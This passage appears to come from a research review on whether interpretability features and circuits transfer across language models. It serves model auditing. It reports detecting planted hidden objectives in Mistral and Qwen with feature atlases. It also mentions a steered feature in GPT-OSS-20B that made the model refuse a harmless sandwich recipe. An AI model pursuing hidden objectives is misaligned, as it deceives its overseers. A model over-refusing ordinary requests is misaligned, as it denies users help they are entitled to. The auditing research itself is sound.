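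But simple features tend to correlate more highly across models than abstract ones. A feature for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.830 with its match, while one for the general concept of being had 0.295. Two features that fire on one fixed phrase will agree on nearly every token, but abstract features have many borderline cases on which they can differ. Wang and colleagues also noticed that a pair with a higher correlation was not always closer in meaning. These limits matter for audits, where the features of interest are closer to the abstract kind.

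Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the features are also arranged the same way. They paired features by correlation and then compared the pairs' decoder directions using SVCCA and RSA. SVCCA keeps each dictionary's main axes, finds the weighted combinations of axes that correlate most strongly across the pairs, and averages those correlations. RSA checks whether features that are far apart in one model have partners that are far apart in the other. High scores are easier to get with SVCCA than with RSA because SVCCA allows the axes to be stretched and recombined freely.

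| Study | What it compared | Measure | Result | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Neurons, GPT-2 medium, five seeds | Share with excess correlation above 0.5 | 1.3% | Already subtracted |
| Wang and colleagues | Neurons, Pythia and Mamba | Average best correlation | 0.291 | 0.078 |
| Wang and colleagues | SAE features, Pythia and Mamba | Average best correlation | 0.681 | Below 0.196 in 99% of cases |
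| Lan and colleagues | SAE features, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | SVCCA | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Lan and colleagues | SAE features, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | RSA | 0.195 | 0.0004 |

The Gemma scores are for the middle layers, where agreement was highest, and cover only features that passed a filter. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner, which typically left 20% of the pairs. Among these, some topics matched better than others. Between two small Pythia models, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, against 0.15 after shuffling. Between two generations of Gemma, features for countries scored 0.39, against 0.17 after shuffling, a difference that could have arisen by chance (p = 0.07).

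Like Pythia and Mamba, the models in each of these pairs share a tokenizer, which made their features easier to line up.

### Training one dictionary for several models

Researchers can train a single dictionary on several models at once instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. They grouped each model's tokens into stretches that spell the same text across models, so the tokenizers did not have to match. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is meant to be the same feature in all four. During training, the four models jointly determine which features are active half of the time. The rest of the time a single model determines them, so that an auditor can later use the dictionary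 with only the model under examination.

Used with one model at a time, the shared dictionary was almost as accurate as separate SAEs, explaining 96.6% as much variance. The strengths of its features were also 1.8 times as correlated across models as those of separate SAEs matched afterwards. This higher correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because training rewards the dictionary for reconstructing one model's activations from another model's features. It shows that researchers can build a common list of features, but not that each model would have produced the same list on its own.

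Testing the dictionary on a model it was not trained on is more useful to an auditor. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder. Hunyuan-1.8B, from a different developer, did as well with the frozen dictionary as with its own SAE. Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces most of its standard attention with a different kind, reached 97%. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result with another method. Its SAE was trained on activations from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3, translated into a common space. It left 13–15% of the variance unexplained in those models and 11% in OLMo, without the SAE being retrained.

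Descriptions can also transfer, at least for features that are easy to describe. Ognev and colleagues took each description that clearly identified its feature in at least one model (a score of 0.9 or more out of 1) and tested it on all four models. The average score was 0.85, but only about 17% of features had a description that clear.

The features' effects are less consistent across models. Ognev and colleagues scored each described feature on how well it reflects its input and on how it affects the model's output. Between models, the input scores had a correlation of 0.52 and the output scores 0.48. Steering with the same feature pushed every model toward the same concept, but features that detect a particular token never worked for steering. The researchers call the functional agreement partial. An auditor could reuse a description to decide where to look, but would still have to test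 what the feature does in the new model.

### Features found in only one model

Auditors also want to know what a new model has that a studied one lacks. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models, A and B, to answer this. It combines their activations for the same text into a single list of feature strengths and rebuilds each model's activations from that list. Each feature i therefore has two decoder directions, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ, and their lengths show how much each model uses it:

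Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 means the feature is shared, a value near 1 means it belongs to A, and a value near 0 means it belongs to B.

Crosscoders tend to miss exclusive features. Training reduces the error for both models together, so a feature that helps with both is worth more than one that helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore divided the dictionary in advance. Their dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) has a set of features for A only, a set for B only, and a shared set S. Its training loss is

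‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + an auxiliary term

where ĥ_A may use only the features in A and S, and ĥ_B only those in B and S. A feature in A's set gains nothing by helping with B, so training no longer pushes it to become shared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) describes the opposite approach, which reserves some features as shared and penalizes them less, so that they absorb what the models have in common and leave the rest free to specialize.

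Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of two simulated models. It found more of the 102 than an ordinary crosscoder or one with reserved shared features, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It usually also raised more false alarms. Some were shared concepts that it had placed in an exclusive set, and others matched no concept. False alarms are a natural result of the design, because the size of each exclusive set is fixed before anyone knows how much the models differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false alarms because an auditor can only check features that the DFC finds.

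They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. Among the exclusive features they found:

- **Qwen3-8B:** a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Unsteered, the model refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower features covered Taiwan and Hong Kong.
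- **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:** a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.
- **GPT-OSS-20B:** a feature that controls refusals over copyright. When the researchers strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.
- **DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B:** another feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

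The researchers expected the political features because of earlier work, but they did not expect the copyright feature, so the copyright feature is better evidence that the method can reveal something new.

To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, they fitted a linear map between the two models without using the crosscoder, used it to carry the feature's direction into the other model, and steered each model with its version. An AI judge rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. All the main features scored 5, the maximum, meaning that the map could not carry their effects over. Llama may well represent the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but they found no direction in Llama with the effect that the feature's direction had in Qwen.

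The list of exclusive features also depends on the random seed. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the Llama–Qwen DFC three times, changing only the seed. The broad party-alignment feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature and the narrower Chinese ones each appeared in only two of the three runs. An auditor who trained a single DFC could easily have missed one of these features.

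### Using a comparison to direct an audit

Most of the features the DFC labeled exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the DFC as a screening tool. The auditor compares the new model with a studied one, has a language model describe the exclusive features, and picks out those that sound worrying. The auditor must still steer the new model with each of these features and test its behavior directly, so the comparison saves work only by shortening the list of things to test.

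Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one dictionary, or atlas, on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so that an auditor could describe its features once and reuse the descriptions for other models. For a new model, they fitted only a decoder D, which predicts the model's activations h from the atlas features z. They then trained a second SAE on the part that the atlas could not explain, h − Dz, to find the features an auditor would examine first.

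Wu and Che tested this on hidden objectives they had planted in Mistral and Qwen models, such as promoting an invented dessert brand or arguing for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, the planted objective was the top-ranked feature in the unexplained part, and suppressing that feature stopped the behavior completely. On Mistral, they also trained an ordinary SAE and a two-model crosscoder, and neither ranked the objective first. This is a strong result for a comparison with studied models, although objectives this odd are probably easier to separate from normal behavior than a slight tendency to flatter.

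The atlas's feature strengths z come from running the four studied models on the text and don't use the new model's activations. An atlas feature that fires on a prompt is therefore evidence only about the studied models until the auditor shows that it also matters in the new one. The atlas also left 59% of the variance unexplained in Mistral and 73% in Qwen, compared with 31–53% in the models it was trained on, so the unexplained part must contain a great deal of ordinary computation. Ognev and colleagues got a much better fit with their own dictionary by fitting an encoder as well as a decoder. The decoder alone reached 80% of the variance that Gemma's own SAE explained, and the two together reached 98%.

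In Qwen2.5, where nothing had been planted, the unexplained part included a group of features for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order above individual rights. Steering along these features changed how the model framed political questions but did not affect its responses to 100 unrelated prompts. Wu and Che present the features only as a difference from the four models in that atlas. The same features could have looked ordinary in comparison with a different set of models.

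This dependence on the reference models also limits which problems a comparison can reveal. If the studied model and the new one both flatter their users, the feature for flattery is shared, so a list of differences will not include it. The auditor would have to find it among the features already described and test it in the new model.

Crosscoders can struggle to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version, even though this might seem the easiest case. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered "mirror features", a problem earlier researchers had also reported. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a variant designed for narrow fine-tuning, where the change an auditor is looking for may be a very small part of the model's activations.

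## Do models solve the same task with the same circuit?

Two models can share a feature but compute it differently or use it for different things, so researchers compare circuits to see whether the models work the same way. A reusable circuit would help an auditor more than a reusable feature, because the auditor would know in advance which parts of a new model produce a behavior and what removing them would do.

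### How activation patching finds a circuit

Researchers find circuits mainly by activation patching, the method Marks and Tegmark used to locate truth in LLaMA-2. They start with two prompts that are nearly identical but have opposite answers. A model should answer "Yes" to "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:", the clean prompt, and "No" to the corrupt prompt, which swaps the numbers. They then:

1. run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations;
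2. run it on the corrupt prompt and record its answer;
3. run the corrupt prompt again, but replace one activation, such as one attention head's output at the last token, with the saved one;
4. measure how far the answer moves from "No" toward "Yes";
5. repeat this for the other heads, MLPs and token positions.

The measurement uses logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Let d be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". The normalized logit difference is

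score = (d_patched − d_corrupt) / (d_clean − d_corrupt)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. If d is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupt prompt and −1 after the patch, the score is 3/8, or 0.375. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) used this measure on Mamba, so the method is not limited to transformers. It also warns that if the model gets a pair of prompts the wrong way round, the denominator is negative and a high score means the patch made the answer worse.

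The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that copying a clean activation into the corrupt run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying a corrupt activation into the clean run tests whether the activation it replaces was necessary. The choice of measure can also change the result. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the last token of a sentence's subject looked much more important for recalling a fact when the researchers measured probability instead of logit difference. Two teams could therefore find different circuits in two models only because they used different methods.

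### Induction heads

The best-known circuit that recurs across models is the one behind induction heads. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers do this. The first copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came before. At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies the token there.

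Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. They studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads formed early in training in models of every size with more than one layer. In small models, removing these heads greatly reduced in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was only correlational.

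Later work found a second mechanism, function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared them with induction heads in 12 models. In 7 models, the top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap, and in the other 5 the overlap was 5–15%. An auditor who found only a new model's induction heads would therefore miss part of what the model uses to learn from a prompt.

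Induction heads can also appear in different layers depending on the model's design. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a model with multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information that heads read from earlier tokens. All five of the model's induction heads were in layer 12, whereas earlier work had found induction heads spread over several layers.

### Modular addition

The classic counterexample to universality is modular addition, in which 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. Small networks trained on this task place each number a on a circle:

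E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa)

where w depends on the size of the clock and on a frequency that the network learns. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that networks then use one of two algorithms. In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles to get the point (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)). This involves multiplying numbers from the two inputs, which attention can do. In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead:

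½(E(a) + E(b)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint between a and b lies on a line through the center of the circle. The angle of that line depends only on a + b, so a Pizza network can compute the answer from it. But the midpoint is close to the center when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the center is the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although the sums differ. A Pizza network should therefore be less confident about such pairs, unlike a Clock network.

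Zhong and colleagues found this difference between a network with fixed attention and one with ordinary, learned attention. When they isolated one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula explained 75%.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) challenge this counterexample in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that both kinds of network follow one more general algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder means it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second means it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same frequency similarly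 favors some candidate answers, and adding up the groups singles out the correct one. McCracken and colleagues found this in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, even though the details of the computation differed.

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, by many of the same researchers, re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. When it analyzed all neurons of one frequency together, the supposed Clock network had the same flat, disc-shaped representation as the Pizza network. The paper concludes that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. Design still made some difference. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without first adding or averaging them, learned a doughnut-shaped representation.

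Researchers have also disagreed about how the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained to combine group elements work. McCracken and colleagues report that another team trained networks under the same conditions, found a different algorithm, and so refuted the original account. If researchers can disagree this much about very small networks, an auditor who reads that two large models use different circuits should first check that the researchers described both at the same level of detail.

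### Comparing two numbers in six language models

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) looked for one circuit in language models from three families. They asked questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and chose six models that answered at least 98% of 1,000 random examples correctly. They then patched each model on pairs of prompts with the two numbers swapped.

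The most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-3B. Patching the first digit of either number changed the answer, as expected, since the first digit usually decides which number is larger. At the last token, two heads in layer 24 scored 0.37 and 0.20, and no other head scored above 0.08. The same two heads scored highest with two-digit and eight-digit numbers.

Bhardia and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Along the top two directions, "Yes" and "No" prompts were mixed before layer 24 and clearly separate after it. The researchers also took the main direction of either head's output and added it to that output or subtracted it. This steadily shifted the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" and often reversed its answer.

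They traced the connections with path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another. A head in layer 20 fed both of the layer-24 heads. One of those two was the main input to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other to a neuron that promotes "No".

The other three Qwen models also had one or two heads, a little past the middle of the model, that seemed to write the answer. Llama and Gemma differed:

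| Model | Accuracy | Top head | Its score | Next-best score | Are "Yes" and "No" separate before that layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8% | Layer 17, head 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | Layer 24, head 5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7% | Layer 22, head 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | Layer 18, head 15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | No |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 98.1% | Layer 15, head 4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | Yes, from layer 13 |
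| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 99.8% | Layer 25, head 8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | Partly, from layer 18 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Llama and Gemma compute the answer earlier and across many components, so their top heads only pass on or amplify an existing signal. An auditor who applied the Qwen explanation to Gemma would look for one or two decisive heads and find none, even though Gemma answers just as accurately.

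The evidence for this difference is stronger for Gemma than for Llama. Bhardia and colleagues report that no head clearly stands out in either model, but Llama's top head scored 2.6 times as much as the next one, a larger ratio than in any of the Qwen models. The case for Llama therefore depends on the early separation of "Yes" and "No". Principal component analysis can miss a signal that accounts for little of the variation, so a trained probe might also find the answer earlier in the Qwen models. The researchers did not trace connections in Llama or Gemma because they had no small set of heads to start from. They showed that the Qwen circuit is missing there, but not what those models use instead.

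Even among the Qwen models, the connections differ more than the heads do. The strongest connection Bhardia and colleagues measured between two heads scored 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B.

### Retraining the same model

Differences between families could come from data, design or chance. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured the effect of chance alone by training small transformers repeatedly with different random seeds. They trained 50 copies of each design with 2, 4 or 8 layers, and 5 copies of each 12-layer design. For each head, they recorded how much attention every token paid to every earlier token, and found the most similar head in the same layer of another copy:

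stability of a head = average over the other copies of (highest cosine with any head in the same layer)

Middle layers were generally the least stable. In one 8-layer design, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5. The drop was larger in deeper models and with longer prompts. Unstable heads also tended to matter more to the model's predictions in later layers than in earlier ones, although the correlations were small and noisy. This would be a problem for auditors, because the heads they most need to find might be the hardest to find again in another copy of the model.

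Part of the dip may come from how the score works. Heads within an early or late layer resemble one another, so each has several good potential matches in another copy. Middle-layer heads are more distinctive and have fewer, so their lower scores don't necessarily mean that training is more random in those layers.

Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models with almost no effect on performance. Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads. They measured the stream with CKA and the heads with the cosine similarity of their attention patterns, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. If the residual stream is more stable, that would help explain how copies with different heads can behave alike.

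Heads can also change roles within a single training run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. One task, called indirect object identification, was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Pythia, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped copying names at 30 billion, but the model kept doing the task because other heads took over.

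Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of this algorithm contributed to the answer. The contributions stayed fairly stable during training and were similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But the same type of head can have a different effect in another family. Copy-suppression heads, which make repeated words less likely, worked against the correct name in the original GPT-2 circuit but supported it in Pythia. The study covered only Pythia models, all trained on the same data, so its finding that algorithms persist across scale may not hold for models from other developers.

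### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

Some researchers think that a model's design determines whether its circuits are easy to find. In standard attention, each head has its own queries, which determine what it looks for, and its own keys and values, which determine what it can find and copy. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that this sharing concentrates circuits in a few heads. He compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, and counted how many heads he had to remove to cause 80% of the possible damage to a task.

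| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | no working circuit, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts known to all sizes in the family | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

If the explanation held generally, it would help auditors, because many current models use grouped-query attention. But Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in data, tokenizer and training recipe. For factual recall, he gave them differently worded prompts. Bhardia and colleagues studied six models and describe the computation in two of them, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, as spread out, even though both use grouped-query attention.

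The head counts may also exaggerate the difference. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 12 heads in each layer share only two sets of keys and values, so removing one set can disable half the heads in a layer. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer for both names and facts. A head that early may be necessary for almost everything the model does, rather than part of a circuit for either task. Venkatesh checked that removing a random middle-layer head did no damage, but a better control would be to remove the critical first-layer head and test the model on an unrelated task.

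### How much do circuits vary within one model?

Differences between two models are hard to interpret without knowing how much circuits differ within one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured this in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They created variants of four simple tasks by changing the grammar, difficulty or kind of words, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on another variant of the same task in the same model. Their test, called faithfulness, keeps the circuit intact and disrupts the rest of the model:

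faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything disrupted) / (full model's score − score with everything disrupted)

In only 43 of 136 pairs of task variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. One task was to remember which object is in which box. In Qwen, the circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This task supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the overall figure is weaker evidence about the other tasks. For sequence completion, the task that induction heads perform, the circuits transferred both ways in all nine pairs.

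A circuit that works on a whole dataset can also combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task and searched for a single circuit in Llama. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, even though the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. An auditor who tests a circuit from one model in another should test several variants of the task in both, because otherwise they could mistake the effect of a change in wording for a difference between models.

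Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families for two further properties, consistency and specificity. A task's circuit is consistent if different examples of the task use the same parts, and specific if removing it damages that task more than removing another task's circuit does. They found the circuits with a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching.

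With circuits built from whole attention heads and MLPs, a typical example shared 89% of its circuit with the common circuit for its task, but removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With circuits built from individual neurons, that difference was 29.4 points, but a typical example shared only 4% of its circuit with the common one. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits built from SAE features were about as task-specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across examples.

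If two models appear to share a circuit made of heads and MLPs, they may share only the parts that almost every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. An auditor comparing models needs the circuit for an unrelated task as a control, and has to use the same method throughout. When Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same task, the resulting circuits overlapped by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while circuits that the first method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

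Relationships between tasks may be easier to compare across models than the circuits themselves. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) grouped tasks by how well one task's circuit worked on another, and found moderate agreement between three sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma-2-2B.

### Shared circuits in vision models

Image classifiers provide some of the strongest recent evidence for shared circuits. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026), Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues trained a common set of features on pairs of large vision models, covering many layers at once, and found the features each model uses to recognize a class such as "rabbit". Typically, a few hundred features belonged to both models' circuits, and these alone gave 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. The researchers also transferred a class from one model to the other without training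 the second model.

Hundreds of other features were available in both models, but only one model's circuit used them. The caveat about SharedSAE also applies here because the researchers trained one dictionary on both models.

### Algorithms, component types and wiring

Component types are the easiest part of an explanation to reuse. An auditor can run the repeated-token test on every head of a new transformer to find its induction heads. The auditor must then remove or patch those heads to see what they do in that model.

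An algorithm found in one model is a good first hypothesis for how another model does the same simple task, but its usefulness depends on how precise the description is. "Compare the first digits, then write yes or no" fits all six models that Bhardia and colleagues tested, but an auditor can't use it to decide which heads to monitor. A description of the exact heads and the connections between them is precise enough for that, but this wiring can change with the random seed or even during training, so the auditor has to trace it again in each model.

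All this evidence comes from narrow tasks with clear right answers, such as adding numbers or choosing a name. Tigges and colleagues expect more variety in complex tasks, which models can solve in more ways, and Venkatesh leaves open whether his result extends to deception. None of these studies traced a circuit for deception or flattery in two families, so auditors have little basis to assume that such a circuit would transfer between families.

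## Does a mechanism sit at the same relative depth in every model?

Even if an auditor has to trace a circuit again in each new model, knowing roughly where to look would shorten the search. Researchers often estimate the location from relative depth, so if they found a mechanism at layer 24 of 32 in one model, they would search around layer 60 of 80 in another.

Saying that a mechanism sits at the same depth in two models can mean three things. It can mean that the mechanism appears the same fraction of the way through each model's layers, or only that both models go through the same stages in the same order, possibly at different depths. It can also mean that an intervention such as steering works best at the same fraction of the way through both models, which may be false even when the other two claims are true.

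### The same place with a different role

Bhardia and colleagues found number-comparison heads in six models, and the heads' locations show why relative depth is useful and how it can mislead. In Qwen2.5-3B, the top head is in layer 24 of 36. The same relative depth in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, is layer 19, but the top head is in layer 18. An auditor who reused layer number 24 would have been six layers off instead of one.

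| Model | Top head | Relative depth | Layer whose input first separates "Yes" from "No" | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 of 28 | 0.61 | 18 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 of 36 | 0.67 | 25 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 of 36 | 0.61 | 23 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 | 0.64 | 19 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 15 of 32 | 0.47 | 13 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 25 of 42 | 0.60 | 18 (partly) | 0.43 |

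The Qwen models' average relative depth of 0.63 predicts layer 20 in Llama, which is five layers too deep. In Gemma it predicts layer 26 or 27, only one or two layers deeper than the actual top head in layer 25. But Gemma's head only passes on an existing signal, while the Qwen heads seem to create it. The signal first appears at a similar depth in Gemma and Llama, and much later in all four Qwen models.

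A match like Gemma's could also easily happen by chance. If two unrelated heads were each equally likely to be at any relative depth between 0.4 and 0.8, they would fall within 0.05 of each other 23% of the time.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a second example. The heads that read a prompt's examples are in layers 21–29 of 36 in Qwen3-4B (relative depth 0.58 to 0.81) and in layers 14–27 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B (0.50 to 0.96). An auditor who scaled Qwen's range to Llama's depth would search about layers 16 to 23 and miss reading heads on both sides. Roles differed here too. In Llama, the heads that scored highest on a generic induction test suppressed the reading heads, and removing those induction heads made the reading heads attend to the examples.

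### Two coding models that agree on content but not location

In *What, Where, and How*, Piotr Wilam tested content and location separately. He compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, with DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, which has 32, on 58 constructs of the programming language Python and 57 of Rust. For each construct, such as the "for" loop, he generated 50 prompts that used it and 50 in which its keyword appeared in some other role, for example in a comment or a variable name. Let A be the set of neurons that fire strongly on every prompt of the first kind, and B the set that fire strongly on every prompt of the second kind. Then

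concept fraction = (number of neurons in A but not in B) / (number of neurons in A)

A high fraction means that much of the circuitry responds to the construct and not just to the word.

Largely the same constructs had high fractions in both models. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the fractions peaked at very different layers, around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust in Qwen, and at layers 6–7 for both languages in DeepSeek. Wilam puts the gap at 12 to 13 layers, which fits the Python peaks, but the Rust peaks are 10 or 11 layers apart. The peaks are also far apart in relative depth, at 0.61 to 0.68 in Qwen and about 0.2 in DeepSeek. An auditor who used relative depth to convert Qwen's layer 19 would look at DeepSeek's layer 22, about 15 layers too deep.

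Qwen's and DeepSeek's circuits also grew differently for six simple Python keywords, including "import" and "break". Qwen's had a burst of active neurons at layers 2–3, while DeepSeek's were nearly empty until layers 10–12 and then grew steadily. This casts some doubt on DeepSeek's early peak, because for these keywords a high fraction at layer 6 or 7 may come from only a handful of neurons. Wilam describes the peak as the layer with the cleanest signal, which need not be the layer with the most activity.

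Where a concept appears also depends on how it is measured. When Wilam trained probes on Qwen to tell real uses of a Python construct from stray keywords, they were 97.6% to 99.7% accurate at every layer, so probes alone would not have revealed a special band. Removing neurons gave more support for the late band. For four Python constructs, removing the construct's own neurons clearly hurt predictions about that construct more than predictions about the stray keyword, with the largest effects at layers 18–21. The same test failed for "break". Wilam did not run it on DeepSeek, so there is no causal evidence for the early band.

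Two models are enough to show that location can differ when content agrees, but not how often this happens. Qwen and DeepSeek differ in data, design and starting weights, and the study cannot separate these possible causes. The agreement on content may also come partly from the programming languages, because a construct's fraction depends heavily on how ambiguous its keyword is, which is the same for both models. Wilam's advice is still sensible. An auditor can reuse the list of concepts as a starting point, but has to find the layers again.

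### Do the stages come in the same order?

If mechanisms appeared in the same order in every model, that would be useful even if their relative depths differed. For example, if models always computed a word's meaning before its emotional tone, an auditor who had located where a model computes meaning could skip the earlier layers when looking for tone.

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, found good evidence for a shared order among properties of words. They took 58 properties that psychologists have measured, such as how common a word is, how concrete, and how pleasant. They then trained probes for each property at every layer of ten models with 24 to 64 layers. Five were decoders, which generate text from left to right like today's chatbots, and five were encoders, which read a whole passage at once. They summarized each property's location by its center of mass:

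center of mass = Σ (ℓ/L) · gₗ / Σ gₗ

where ℓ is the layer, L is the number of layers, and gₗ is how much better the probe does at that layer than at the worst one, after subtracting the score of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

Properties such as word frequency tended to come earlier than properties such as pleasantness and concreteness. When Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged each word's activations over 50 sentences, the order of the 58 properties had a correlation above 0.30 in every pair of models, and reached more than 0.70 between models of the same type. But the result depends on how they presented the words. Words shown alone gave later peaks and a noisier order, while words shown in sentences gave flat curves, on which probes kept 80% to 90% of their best score through much of the network. A center of mass computed from a flat curve depends on small differences. The order may therefore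 be real without helping an auditor much in choosing a layer, because many layers would work about equally well for reading a property.

The evidence is weaker for concepts closer to those auditors care about. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) studied 17 concepts, including deception, urgency and threat severity. For each concept, Henry collected about 250 pairs of passages, one expressing the concept and one meant not to, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations at every layer. The separation between the groups often peaks at several depths, so Henry divided each model's layers into segments around these peaks and recorded the first layer after the strongest segment. Averaged across 23 models, the relative depth of that layer ranged from 0.63 for how specific a passage is to 0.91 for threat severity.

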